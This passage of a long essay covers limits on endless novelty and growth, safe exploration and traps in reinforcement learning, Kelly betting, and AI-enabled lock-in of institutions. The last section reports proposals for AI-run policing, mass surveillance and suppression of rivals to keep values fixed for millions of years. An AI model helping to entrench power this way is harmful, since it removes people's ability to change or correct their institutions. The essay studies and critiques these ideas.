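He makes a deliberately generous estimate of how many human experiences there could be. He assumes a brain with 100 trillion neurons, about a thousand times as many as ours, each with 100 trillion possible states, and counts any difference in any neuron over ten seconds as a new experience. The total is 10^(1.4 × 10¹⁵), which is finite. An immortal who had been through them all could find something new only by having experiences that no human brain can have. Skipping some of them would only make the immortal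 repeat experiences or move beyond human ones sooner.

One reader objected that people aren't closed systems, so being in the same state in different surroundings is not a repetition. The objection is right that a person needn't get stuck in a loop, but the experiences themselves would still recur if the brain stayed the same size. The reader also argued that repetition wouldn't matter even if it happened. On this view, if a trillion-year-old falls in love, the love is worth no less because the same thing happened 500 billion years earlier.

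Schwitzgebel was unsure about this, and described an acquaintance's mother with severe amnesia who kept begging to go to Las Vegas and complaining that she never got to go any more. Her son took her, and the day they came back she begged to go again. If she enjoyed the trip, forgetting it didn't undo the enjoyment. But many people also want their lives to build on what came before, and a series of forgotten trips can't give them that.

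Another reader doubted that a bigger mind would find anything really new, arguing that a high-resolution picture is only a patchwork of smaller pictures, so someone who has seen all the small ones gains nothing from the larger ones. By the same reasoning, someone who has read every possible sentence would gain nothing from a novel. A combination of familiar parts can still be new, although there may be some size beyond which the differences stop mattering.

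A third objection is that people already accept great changes in themselves. A five-year-old can't imagine caring about the concerns of a seventy-year-old, yet we don't usually think of growing up as a kind of death. But small changes add up. If each century's self kept 99% of what the previous one valued, little more than a third of the original values would be left after 10,000 years. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the later selves carry on anything the earlier ones cared about.

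An immortal could also combine the two options by keeping a fixed character and adding to an endless diary. The character would remain recognisable, and the character and diary together would never repeat. Individual moments of experience would still recur, because a character of fixed size can take in only so much of the diary at once, but that is much milder than an endless loop.

### Boredom and repeatable pleasures

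Boredom could spoil an immortal life long before it ran out of new states. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that it inevitably would, using Karel Čapek's play about Elina Makropulos. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin recount his argument in *Immortality and Boredom* (2014). By Williams's count, Makropulos is 342, and an elixir has kept her at age 42 for three centuries. Everything that could make sense to someone of her character has already happened to her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

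Williams thought she had run out of *categorical desires*, the ones that give a person a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a great project. Wanting pain relief doesn't count, because someone can want it for as long as they live and still not want to live.

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures lose their appeal, but others, such as good food, music and sex, can be enjoyed repeatedly. The philosopher Corliss Lamont remarked that he had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. According to the summary of Fischer's paper in Against Professional Philosophy (2020), such pleasures need to be suitably spaced.

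A simple model shows how much the spacing between repetitions matters. Suppose that hearing a piece of music uses up 90% of your interest in it, and that half of the missing interest returns each year. If you listen every week, your interest settles at about 1.5% of its original level. If you listen once a year, it settles at 53%, and if you wait five years, at 97%. Someone with 1,826 such pleasures could have a different one every day for ever, each almost as good as the first time. That life would repeat every five years, but it need not be boring.

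Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin add that many projects, such as curing diseases or helping friends, don't aim at one's own pleasure. They suspect that pessimists picture life as a library with a fixed number of books, whereas people keep writing new ones and get more out of old ones as they age. This is a good answer for any period we can imagine, but it doesn't cover unlimited time. An alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10^(886,000) texts of 600,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel. A reader who can't take in anything longer therefore has a finite library and would eventually have to reread.

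Forgetting would make repetition easier to bear. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes the suggestion that people could "recycle" their categorical desires once they had forgotten satisfying them. A character in The Splintered Mind's *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014) makes the same point about ornamental carp, which can meet an old acquaintance as a stranger every time. Belshaw argues in *Immortality, Memory and Imagination* (2015) that boredom requires a powerful memory and imagination, so a being with weaker ones might escape it. These replies remove the boredom by accepting the side of Schwitzgebel's dilemma in which the immortal forgets.

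Some philosophers have a different worry, that immortals would always put things off because there would always be time. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that this applies only to people who can't die at all. Someone immune only to ageing and disease could still die by falling off a cliff, so they would have good reason not to wait for ever. One researcher put such a person's average lifespan at 5,775 years.

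The philosopher A. G. Gorman thinks the best version of Williams's argument supports a weaker conclusion, that a few people with unusual minds might enjoy endless life but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The bet is worse if you can't stop living. Makropulos could refuse the elixir, so she was unhappy for some years rather than forever.

### Interest when nothing needs doing

Technology might change our minds so that we don't get bored. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a future of "post-instrumentality", in which machines do everything so well that human effort is no longer needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that people in such a world would, at worst, have the option of safe and perfect bliss, and that Bostrom asks readers not to dismiss this too quickly. Someone in permanent bliss isn't bored, so Williams's complaint doesn't apply. Any remaining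 objection has to be that novelty or achievement is valuable even to people who don't miss it.

In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom expects "artificial purpose" (challenges that AI designs for people) and intense experiences of beauty to make up for some lost meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh these goods against what is missing.

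Bostrom also asks whether very long lives and enormous populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) reports that this discussion left the reviewer confused about which kind of interestingness he valued. If an experience only has to be new to the person having it, a trillion people can each discover the same theorem. But only the first discovery counts if the experience has to be new to the world, and a larger population then uses up the supply of new experiences faster.

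### Why growth has to stop

Societies face a limit much sooner than minds do. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considers an economy that grows by 2% a year. It would double about every 35 years and be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

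Energy use hits a limit even sooner. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, if energy use on Earth kept growing, waste heat would make the surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy source.

The obvious reply is that value can grow without using more material, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* tests this by assuming, very generously, that one perfect second of life is worth as much as the whole world's annual output today, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person having a year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's figure is 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have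 to become about 20 billion times better.

Karnofsky admits that this doesn't prove such growth impossible, but it makes the idea very hard to believe. He expects instead that growth will fade, that it will speed up until it reaches the limits, or that a catastrophe will end it.

The argument is about growth by a steady percentage. An economy that instead added a fixed amount every year, equal to 2% of today's output, would be only 165 times its present size after 8,200 years. An economy can also change without growing, just as a library can replace its books without getting bigger.

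### Burnout or a steady state

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, argue that a civilisation which doesn't choose to stop growing will collapse. They start from research on cities, where wages, patents and crime tend to rise faster than population. With a scaling exponent of 1.2, doubling a city's population multiplies these quantities by 2.3. If population growth speeds up in the same way, each doubling takes only 87% as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take less than eight times as long as the first, so the city must run out of resources.

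A major innovation can reset the process, but a larger population reaches the next crisis sooner. At the same exponent, a population ten times as large has 37% less time between crises. *Burnout* happens when a civilisation can no longer innovate quickly enough. The alternative, *homeostatic awakening*, is a deliberate turn from growth to stability and well-being. The civilisation must recognise the danger and work out how to change course before burnout.

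Wong and Bartlett say that below an exponent of 2, the intervals between crises add up to infinity, so a civilisation that met every crisis in time could last for ever. Their formula gives this result if each cycle adds the same number of people. If the population instead doubled in each cycle, the intervals would add up to a finite time at any exponent above 1, and the civilisation couldn't last for ever even if it met every crisis in time.

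The evidence for all this is thin, as they acknowledge. They give Bhutan, which pursues "Gross National Happiness", as an example of a country that has chosen another aim, but concede that it may be a special case. They also cite the fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000 and the moratorium on commercial whaling. These show that people can pull back from particular dangers, but neither required a whole civilisation to give up growth.

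Jackson and Criado-Perez reply in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* (2024) that a pattern in cities needn't hold for a civilisation. In India, for example, crime rises more slowly than city population. Countries can also learn from one another's crises, and governments may get better at managing growth. These are good reasons to doubt that burnout is inevitable, but Karnofsky's limit still applies. Even a well-run civilisation would have to stop growing at today's rate, though it might do so without collapsing.

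Wong and Bartlett leave open whether discovery needs unlimited growth. The counting argument suggests that discovery could continue without it for any practical period. A society with a fixed population and an archive of a billion bits could rewrite that archive every second for up to 10^(300 million) years without repeating itself, though it couldn't keep everything it had written.

### When stasis is harmless

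Since a lack of novelty may be harmless, anyone who argues that endless life ends badly must also show that the final state is bad. It helps to ask whether life in that state is good, whether the people in it would endorse it, and whether they could leave.

| State | Is life good? | Would they endorse it? | Could they leave? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A five-year round of varied pleasures and friendships | yes | probably | yes |
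| Permanent bliss, with an off switch | it feels good | yes, but the bliss may be why | only if they can still want to |
| One wonderful dance, forgotten and repeated for a billion years | it feels good | the dancer can't look back on it | no |
| A comfortable police state | partly | only if they never hear of anything better | no |

People will disagree about the first question. Someone who cares only about how life feels may be content with the dance, while someone who values achievement won't be.

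People's approval of a state is evidence that the state is good, but not if the state would make them approve of it either way. If a drug makes people approve of taking it, for example, their approval isn't evidence that taking it is good. A better test is whether people would still choose the state if they knew the alternatives and could think clearly about them.

Leaving a loop requires a way out and a mind that can want it. The dancer has no way out, and he can't want one because he never remembers enough to grow tired of the dance. One of Schwitzgebel's readers argued that an endless loop would be no problem for someone who controlled the transitions. A deterministic mind in a loop will never leave it, so control has to mean that the mind would leave if it preferred something else.

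Stasis is also less likely to be permanent if a society can leave it. Such a society will stay for ever only if its chance of leaving falls fast enough over time, for example because people keep finding good reasons to remain.

However, being able to reverse a decision can be dangerous. A society that gave up a technology because it could kill everyone is safer if nobody can bring it back, even if people later regret the decision. The society could make that decision permanent and still let people change their laws, move away or try other ways of living.

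## Testing agents that learn and gamble without end

A society that keeps trying different ways of living may eventually try a fatal one. Computer scientists study the same danger in *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives an observation and a reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The agent doesn't know its environment in advance, so it has to explore, and it may not be able to undo its mistakes.

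### Why guaranteed success means trying everything

An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. This standard is lenient, since even an agent that has broken itself beyond repair meets it, because nothing it could do from there would earn more. Even so, Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that meeting it is dangerous.

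Suppose an agent has pressed a button 50 times without any benefit and never presses it again. Another possible environment differs only in that the 51st press brings the maximum reward for ever. The agent would have the same experiences in both, so it would also stop at 50 presses there and miss the reward. To be sure of doing well in every environment, it must therefore keep pressing the button for ever. The same applies to any course of action that a computer could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up.

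The proof assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a way of acting that brings almost the maximum reward from then on. An agent that found one could stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents known so far would try everything even if one existed.

The theorem applies to any event. With probability one, either the event happens or, after some time, the agent never again has a steady supply of recognisable opportunities to cause it. An opportunity counts only if the agent would have at least some fixed chance of success, such as 1%. If such opportunities kept coming, the agent would take infinitely many of them, and the event would be certain to happen eventually.

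If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent must either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can nearly always find a way to destroy itself. But an agent with too many scattered backup copies to destroy, even on purpose, would also count as incapacitated, though the label doesn't fit it. The theorem therefore allows an agent to survive unharmed, but only in narrow cases like this one.

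An agent can't get both safety and the guarantee by exploring less and less often. If its chances of trying an unknown action have a finite sum over all steps, it may never try the action. That could save its life if the action is deadly, but could also keep it from finding something much better. If the sum is infinite, the agent will try the action infinitely often.

The guarantee covers every computable environment, including ones where the laws of physics change tomorrow. An agent that considers such environments unlikely can explore less. *AIXI*, an idealised agent designed by Marcus Hutter, gives more weight to simpler environments and maximises its expected reward. It isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring.

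Cohen and colleagues give an example of how a simpler agent of this kind would stop exploring. A familiar action always earns 0.5, and an unfamiliar one earns 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the date never comes. Trying the unfamiliar action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a trial at step 100 fails, the agent becomes 99% sure that the date will never come, and another trial would be worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore sticks with the familiar action from then on and will miss the better one if the date does come.

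### Traps

Asymptotic optimality does not account for damage that an agent has already done. Many researchers instead measure *regret*, which is how much less reward an agent earns than it would have earned by following the best policy from the start. Regret is hard to keep low if the environment contains a *trap*, an action whose long-term loss can never be recovered.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as an action after which the best long-run average reward an agent can get is lower than it would have been after another action. The definition assumes an agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. An ordinary mistake might lose ten steps' worth of reward. That is about 10% of the total for an agent that looks 100 steps ahead and 0.1% for one that looks 10,000 steps ahead, and the share approaches zero as the agent looks further.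 A trap loses a fixed share of the total, however far ahead the agent looks.

On this definition, a loss that no action can avoid is not a trap, because at least one action always gives the best average available. An unavoidable heat death would be an absorbing state but not a trap. Taken literally, the definition also oddly implies that if the long-run average is zero on every path, no action is a trap, even one that ruins the only habitable planet today. Over a long but finite period, it makes more sense to treat traps as a matter of degree and ask how much of the remaining value an action destroys.

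Kosoy uses two mirrored environments to show that no agent can learn to avoid traps by trial and error alone. In one, action A earns 1 at every step, while action B leads to a state that earns 0 for ever. In the other, A and B are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in until it tries an action, and if it chooses the wrong one, it can't recover. Agents that learn well where there are no traps do especially badly here, because they keep exploring and eventually fall into every trap they come across.

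### What safe exploration costs

An agent can avoid traps if someone who knows more helps it. In Kosoy's model, the agent can hand any decision to an adviser who never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. It acts alone only when it is confident that an action is safe. By Kosoy's formulas, an agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead can cut the upper limit on the share of reward it loses by a factor of ten, while consulting the adviser only about ten times as often. The proof also requires a finite number of possible environments, states and actions.

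Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that asks a mentor to act for it when it expects to learn a lot. It asks less and less often, and in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it in a simulated grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee collected more reward than its mentor while asking for help on about 7% of steps. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee explores safely, but it can still fall into a trap when it acts on a mistaken belief.

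A more cautious agent would give up most new discoveries. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that considers enough models of the world to cover, say, 95% of its belief and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. They prove that a pessimistic enough agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event. This applies to good events as well as disasters, so the agent's pessimism could also stop it from finding the first cure for a disease.

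Asking for help less often can also be dangerous. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply an agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round to get its overall chance. They show that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation also works in similar ones, such an agent's total risk can instead approach the mentor's as the number of rounds grows. A falling average risk per round wouldn't be enough, because the risks could still add up to infinity.

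A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends this to agents that must also earn reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that gets stuck in a trap counts as a failure. Its guarantee, a limit on average regret, may take a very long time to become useful. Cutting that limit to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps if one number is enough to describe a situation, and 10²² times as many if it takes ten.

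Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to parents arranging a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. A civilisation has no older civilisation to guide it, but it can rely on the science it already has, or let a small group try something first, provided that a failure can't spread to everyone else.

### What survival teaches a survivor

AIXI assigns probabilities to what it will observe next, and for technical reasons these can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, since a dead agent observes nothing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats this as one possible interpretation.

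Martin and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind acts as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. Whether it treats death as bad therefore depends on the other rewards it could get. Death is the worst outcome if those rewards are all between 0 and 1, but the best if they are all negative, and in that case an agent that knows its environment will kill itself when it can.

They also show that a surviving AIXI comes to expect survival, whatever the true risk. Each time it survives a dangerous step, its belief shifts from the true environment towards one that is otherwise identical but safe. In the limit, its estimated chance of dying falls to zero. If the true risk is constant, no agent lives long enough to reach that limit, but its belief still shifts with every dangerous step it survives.

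Suppose an agent initially considers it equally likely that its environment is safe or that it carries a 1% chance of death per step. After surviving 1,000 steps, the agent will be 99.996% sure that the environment is safe. If the danger is real, about 43 out of a million such agents will live that long. Someone who had counted the deaths would know that the environment was dangerous, but all 43 survivors will be equally confident that it is safe, and each will still have a 1% chance of dying at the next step.

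These agents calculate correctly, but their confidence depends on the odds they started with. An agent that initially gave safety a one-in-a-billion chance would still be almost certain it was in danger after 1,000 steps. Growing confidence is not further evidence of safety, because confidence grows in every agent that survives. In this example, only the agent's own death would be evidence of danger. A real civilisation can do better by also studying near misses, which can lower its confidence while it is still alive.

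An agent's survival record is also weak evidence about dangers it never faced. If AIXI lives beside a cliff and never jumps, it gets no evidence about whether jumping would kill it. Martin and colleagues remark that AIXI learns it will live for ever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. Similarly, a civilisation that has gone 10,000 years without building a certain weapon can't conclude from its survival that the weapon would be safe to build.

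### A bet that ruins almost everyone

Repeated gambles can ruin an agent even if no single loss is fatal. Suppose a player stakes all their wealth on every toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player loses about 5% a round, because a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, over two rounds.

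| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Players who are ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 100 | $13,150 | 52 cents | 14% |
| 1,000 | about $10²³ | about $10⁻²¹ | about 1 in 7,000 |

A tiny number of lucky players keep the average wealth up. After 1,000 rounds, about half of that average comes from players who have thrown at least 714 heads, which only about one player in 10⁴² does. Wealth never reaches exactly zero in this model, but the median player has less than a cent after about 175 rounds, and having so little is in practice an absorbing state.

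A process is *ergodic* if the average over many players at one time equals the average for one player over a long time. This bet is not ergodic. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and Gell-Mann argue that maximising growth over time is more useful in such cases. J. L. Kelly had worked out in 1956 how to do this for games of chance. According to *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), Kelly thought economists' concept of utility was too general to help with the problems he was studying.

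Under *Kelly betting*, a player stakes the share of wealth that gives the fastest long-run growth. If the share is *f*, a head and a tail together multiply wealth by

(1 + 0.5*f*)(1 − 0.4*f*) = 1 + 0.1*f* − 0.2*f*².

This is largest when *f* is a quarter.

| Share staked each round | Growth of average wealth | Growth of a typical player's wealth | Median after 1,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
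| 10% | 0.5% | 0.4% | about $5,400 |
| 25% (Kelly) | 1.25% | 0.6% | about $50,000 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0 | $100 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | about $10⁻²¹ |

### In defence of expected value

Kelly betting is compatible with standard decision theory, under which people should maximise expected *utility*, not expected money. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth will bet exactly as Kelly advises. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) extends this link to other kinds of growth. The dispute is over whether the logarithm reflects a personal preference. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) argues that it is not a utility and only reflects how wealth multiplies. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), by a mathematical economist, criticises one of the most influential papers in ergodicity economics for never defining the problem it is trying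 to solve.

Some people have good reason to care about the average outcome. Suppose a donor's money will save one life for every $5,000, however much there is. If the donor stops at a fixed date, staking everything until then gives the highest expected number of lives saved. But after 1,000 rounds, nearly all of that expected good depends on a run of luck that almost certainly won't happen. If the game never stops and the donor never takes money out, wealth shrinks towards zero with probability one and the money saves nobody.

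Sharing winnings can also bring what members of a group typically receive closer to the average. If ten players each toss their own coin and split the total equally after every round, their wealth typically grows by about 4% a round. Two players who do this still lose about 0.2% a round, while three gain 1.6%. Sharing doesn't help if one coin decides everyone's result, just as extra settlements don't help against a shock that hits them all.

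In other cases, the problem is calculating expected value over too short a period. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that can take a fast route through a crowd or a slow, safe one. On each trip, the fast route earns an average of about 89 points but carries a 1% risk that the robot is destroyed, while the safe route earns 80. The fast route looks better for a single trip, but if the robot has 23 or more deliveries to make, the safe route has the higher expected total. A robot that maximised expected value over its whole working life would therefore choose the safe route.

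The coin bet is harder, because staking everything gives the highest average however many rounds there are. In a review by Baumann and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm still loses money on this bet, though more slowly than a player who always stakes everything. Maximising the long-run average reward doesn't help either, because it still averages over all possible outcomes.

Three methods do better. One learns from data how to rescale an agent's winnings, much as a logarithm would, and rewards the agent for increases on the new scale. Another adds an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the agent's goal. The third makes the agent play many rounds within each training episode, so that its training includes the effects of repeated losses. So far, researchers have tested these methods only on simple problems, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. Nobody yet has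 a good way to measure how far a problem is from being ergodic.

Kelly's rule also fails when every option risks total loss. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule rejects any option with even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. If all of a civilisation's options carry some chance of extinction, the rule rates them all as infinitely bad and gives no way to choose between a reckless plan and a careful one. To compare them, the civilisation would have to estimate its chance of survival under each plan and decide how much survival is worth.

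## Judging whether AI could make institutions permanent

Any plan to keep a civilisation safe for ever needs someone to keep carrying it out, and human institutions have a poor record at this. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Leaders die, their successors want something else, soldiers change sides and neighbours invade. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. This would make *lock-in* possible, where a set of values or institutions becomes so stable that it lasts as long as the civilisation does. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It claims that people could build such an institution, but leaves open whether anyone will.

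Suppose the world's main powers agree on a constitution and set up an institution to uphold it for millions of years. A written text can't settle questions its writers never imagined, so they also store exact copies, in many places, of an AI system that understands the constitution well enough to apply it to new cases. Other AI systems do the institution's work, including policing and defence, so no official or soldier can bring it down by refusing to obey. When a hard case comes up, or newer AI systems are ready to take over, the institution runs a fresh copy of the stored system to get a ruling. It also uses its military and economic superiority to stop anyone from building a rival.

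### Storing values exactly

Digital data can outlast the hardware that holds them, because the institution can repair a damaged copy from the others. Suppose it keeps three copies of one bit (a 0 or a 1), compares them once a year and goes by the majority. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of flipping during the year, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three flip. The chance of that is

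3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 3 in a million. More copies help enormously:

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority each year | Average time to the first error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 330,000 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 100 million years |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion | 29 billion years |
| 9 | 1 in 8 trillion | 8 trillion years |

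Storing a mind would take far more than one bit, but with 23 copies of 10¹⁵ bits (about 125 terabytes), the chance of even one wrong bit in a trillion years would be only about 0.1%. Finnveden and colleagues add that more sophisticated error-correcting codes work better than plain copying, and that running each step of a calculation on several machines protects it from errors too.

This arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. If one failure in every hundred flipped all the copies at once, the chance of a wrong majority among three copies would rise from 3 in a million to about 13 in a million, and adding more copies could not bring it below 10 in a million. A meteorite could destroy all the copies kept in one place, so the institution would spread them across the Earth and later across space. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden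 and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to survive most natural catastrophes, because asteroids and volcanoes do their global damage mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines can run on nuclear power.

### Keeping the meaning the same

Error correction preserves data, but an AI system also has to learn, and what it learns could change its values. Human values seem to be spread over many habits and intuitions that shift with experience, and an AGI's values may be too. Suppose the constitution gives every person a vote, and centuries later someone makes a million copies of a digital mind. The stored judge has to learn about such copying before it can decide whether each copy gets a vote, and its ruling might depend on how someone explains the facts.

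The institution could start many copies of the judge, brief each one differently and take a majority vote. If learning the facts gives each of 101 judges an independent 10% chance of going wrong, a majority will go wrong in only about one case in 10²⁴. But if there is a 10% chance that the facts mislead every judge in the same way, voting leaves the risk at 10%. The institution could also ask judges who haven't heard an argument to question those who have. A disagreement would be a warning, but it wouldn't show whether the better-informed judges had gone wrong or had learnt something true.

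A very cautious institution could keep its systems away from any argument that caused trouble, even if this ended progress in philosophy. It could also halt technological development, so that no new kind of case ever arose. But a society that halted it too early couldn't leave the Earth, where the ageing Sun will kill all complex life in one to two billion years.

The scheme also depends on solving the *alignment problem*, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because the systems don't have to be more capable than people, and they don't have to outperform unsafe AI if the institution can ban it.

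### Opponents, and how long it could last

The institution might have to watch people closely to stop a rebellion. In 2022, computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent, so having an AI watch each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. Computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. If it became ten times cheaper each decade, the annual cost would fall below $1 trillion within thirty years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it kept people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are less sure about computer security, because one hack might cripple a centralised world.

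They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth. Leaving aside interference from aliens, they think a society stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and would give the idea at least a 20% probability. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but can't rule out every source of drift. Even a completely stable institution would end when its usable energy ran out.

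I think the argument can't support durations this long. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the risk of failure must average about 1 in 10 million a year, and for a trillion years, about 1 in 10 trillion. By the 10% standard applied earlier to extinction rates, testers would need about 22 million simulated years without a failure to support the first rate, and 22 trillion to support the second. AI systems might be able to simulate that many years, but every simulation could leave out the same danger.

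### Persistent path-dependence

Lock-in is a central theme of the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical review, quotes his comparison of society to molten glass that can still change shape but may soon set. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, and he is at least as worried about rulers who could change things but never will. Defining lock-in as any state that persists doesn't work well either, because a society might settle into an endless cycle of boom and bust.

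He prefers to ask about events that could easily have gone another way and that predictably change the value of the future for much of civilisation's lifespan. For example, either the United States or China might come to dominate the world after superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives. The winner's system of government might later change completely, but which country won could still affect how well the future goes.

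Critics object that such differences fade over time. Suppose a civilisation has one of two kinds of government, A or B, and a 1% chance per century of switching from either to the other. After *n* centuries, the probability of having A is 0.98ⁿ higher for a civilisation that started with A than for one that started with B. That gap is 13 percentage points after 100 centuries and about two in a billion after 1,000. If the chance of switching halves every century, however, a gap of about 96 points remains for ever. The starting point therefore has a lasting effect only if the chances of switching have a finite sum, as hazards must for a civilisation to last for ever.

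MacAskill gives several reasons why switching might become rare. Rulers could live forever as digital minds, or because medicine had ended ageing. If Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the army and the police with copies of himself. People might choose the next generation's preferences, or fix their own by making themselves unable to doubt a religion. There would also be fewer outside shocks. New inventions would no longer disrupt a civilisation that had discovered every major technology, and a power that dominated the world would have no rivals. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them.

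He also argues that extinction is less exceptional than it looks, because others might take humanity's place. He thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He also puts the chance of aliens eventually settling our part of space at about 50% if nobody from Earth does. If both chances are 50%, our part of space would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. Extinction would still be permanent for humanity, but it might mainly affect who lives in our part of space rather than whether anyone does.

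MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty (strictly, the variance) in how good the future will be, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover. He gives no calculation for this personal estimate.

A regime might also build up its stability gradually. If it can hold power for 10 years, it can use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", but doubling the periods isn't enough to make a regime permanent. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the regime has about a 17% chance of lasting a million years and a 2% chance of lasting a trillion, but no chance of lasting for ever. To have one, its chance of failure would have to shrink quickly enough from one stage to the next.

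### Immortals that change or compete

Robin Hanson argued in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, that immortality alone doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it tends to decay, and its users and programmers keep changing its purpose. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that supports Hanson's point about immortality. Sandberg found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, which suggests that most lose power in other ways first.

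These examples are good evidence against relying on long life alone, but weaker evidence against the whole scheme, because a nation can't restart its founders and ask them whether it has gone astray. Hanson also doubts that designers can keep an AI system's values separate from everything else it learns. Fresh copies of the original judge are meant to address that problem, but nobody has tested them in anything like a government.

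A civilisation's values can also change even if none of its members change theirs. Suppose a thousand independent institutions all keep their founders' values. One cares only about expansion and grows by 2% a year, while the rest grow by 1%. After 1,000 years, it holds about 95% of all resources. Hanson treats this kind of selection as a second route to stable values, different from a takeover by one power, because competition might eventually make the "fittest" values the most common.

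One reply is that institutions with very different aims could all use equally good AI to grow. A patient institution could expand as fast as any other and pursue its real goals later. Selection would also slow down once every star system within reach had an owner, provided the owners could defend them. If attack is easier than defence, or if keeping values fixed makes an institution slower to adapt, selection continues until one power wins. Even the winner might not last for ever. Hanson expects Earth's civilisation to meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years.

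A reader of Overcoming Bias thought immortality dangerous even without advanced AI, because a leader who never died could block any change that threatened his position. The reply was that immortality might well slow innovation, but nothing would last "forever". Another reader suggested that a world power that honestly tried to justify its values might find inconsistencies and have to give some of them up. An institution can avoid this by banning such reasoning, but then it can't correct its mistakes.

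### The perpetual safety machine

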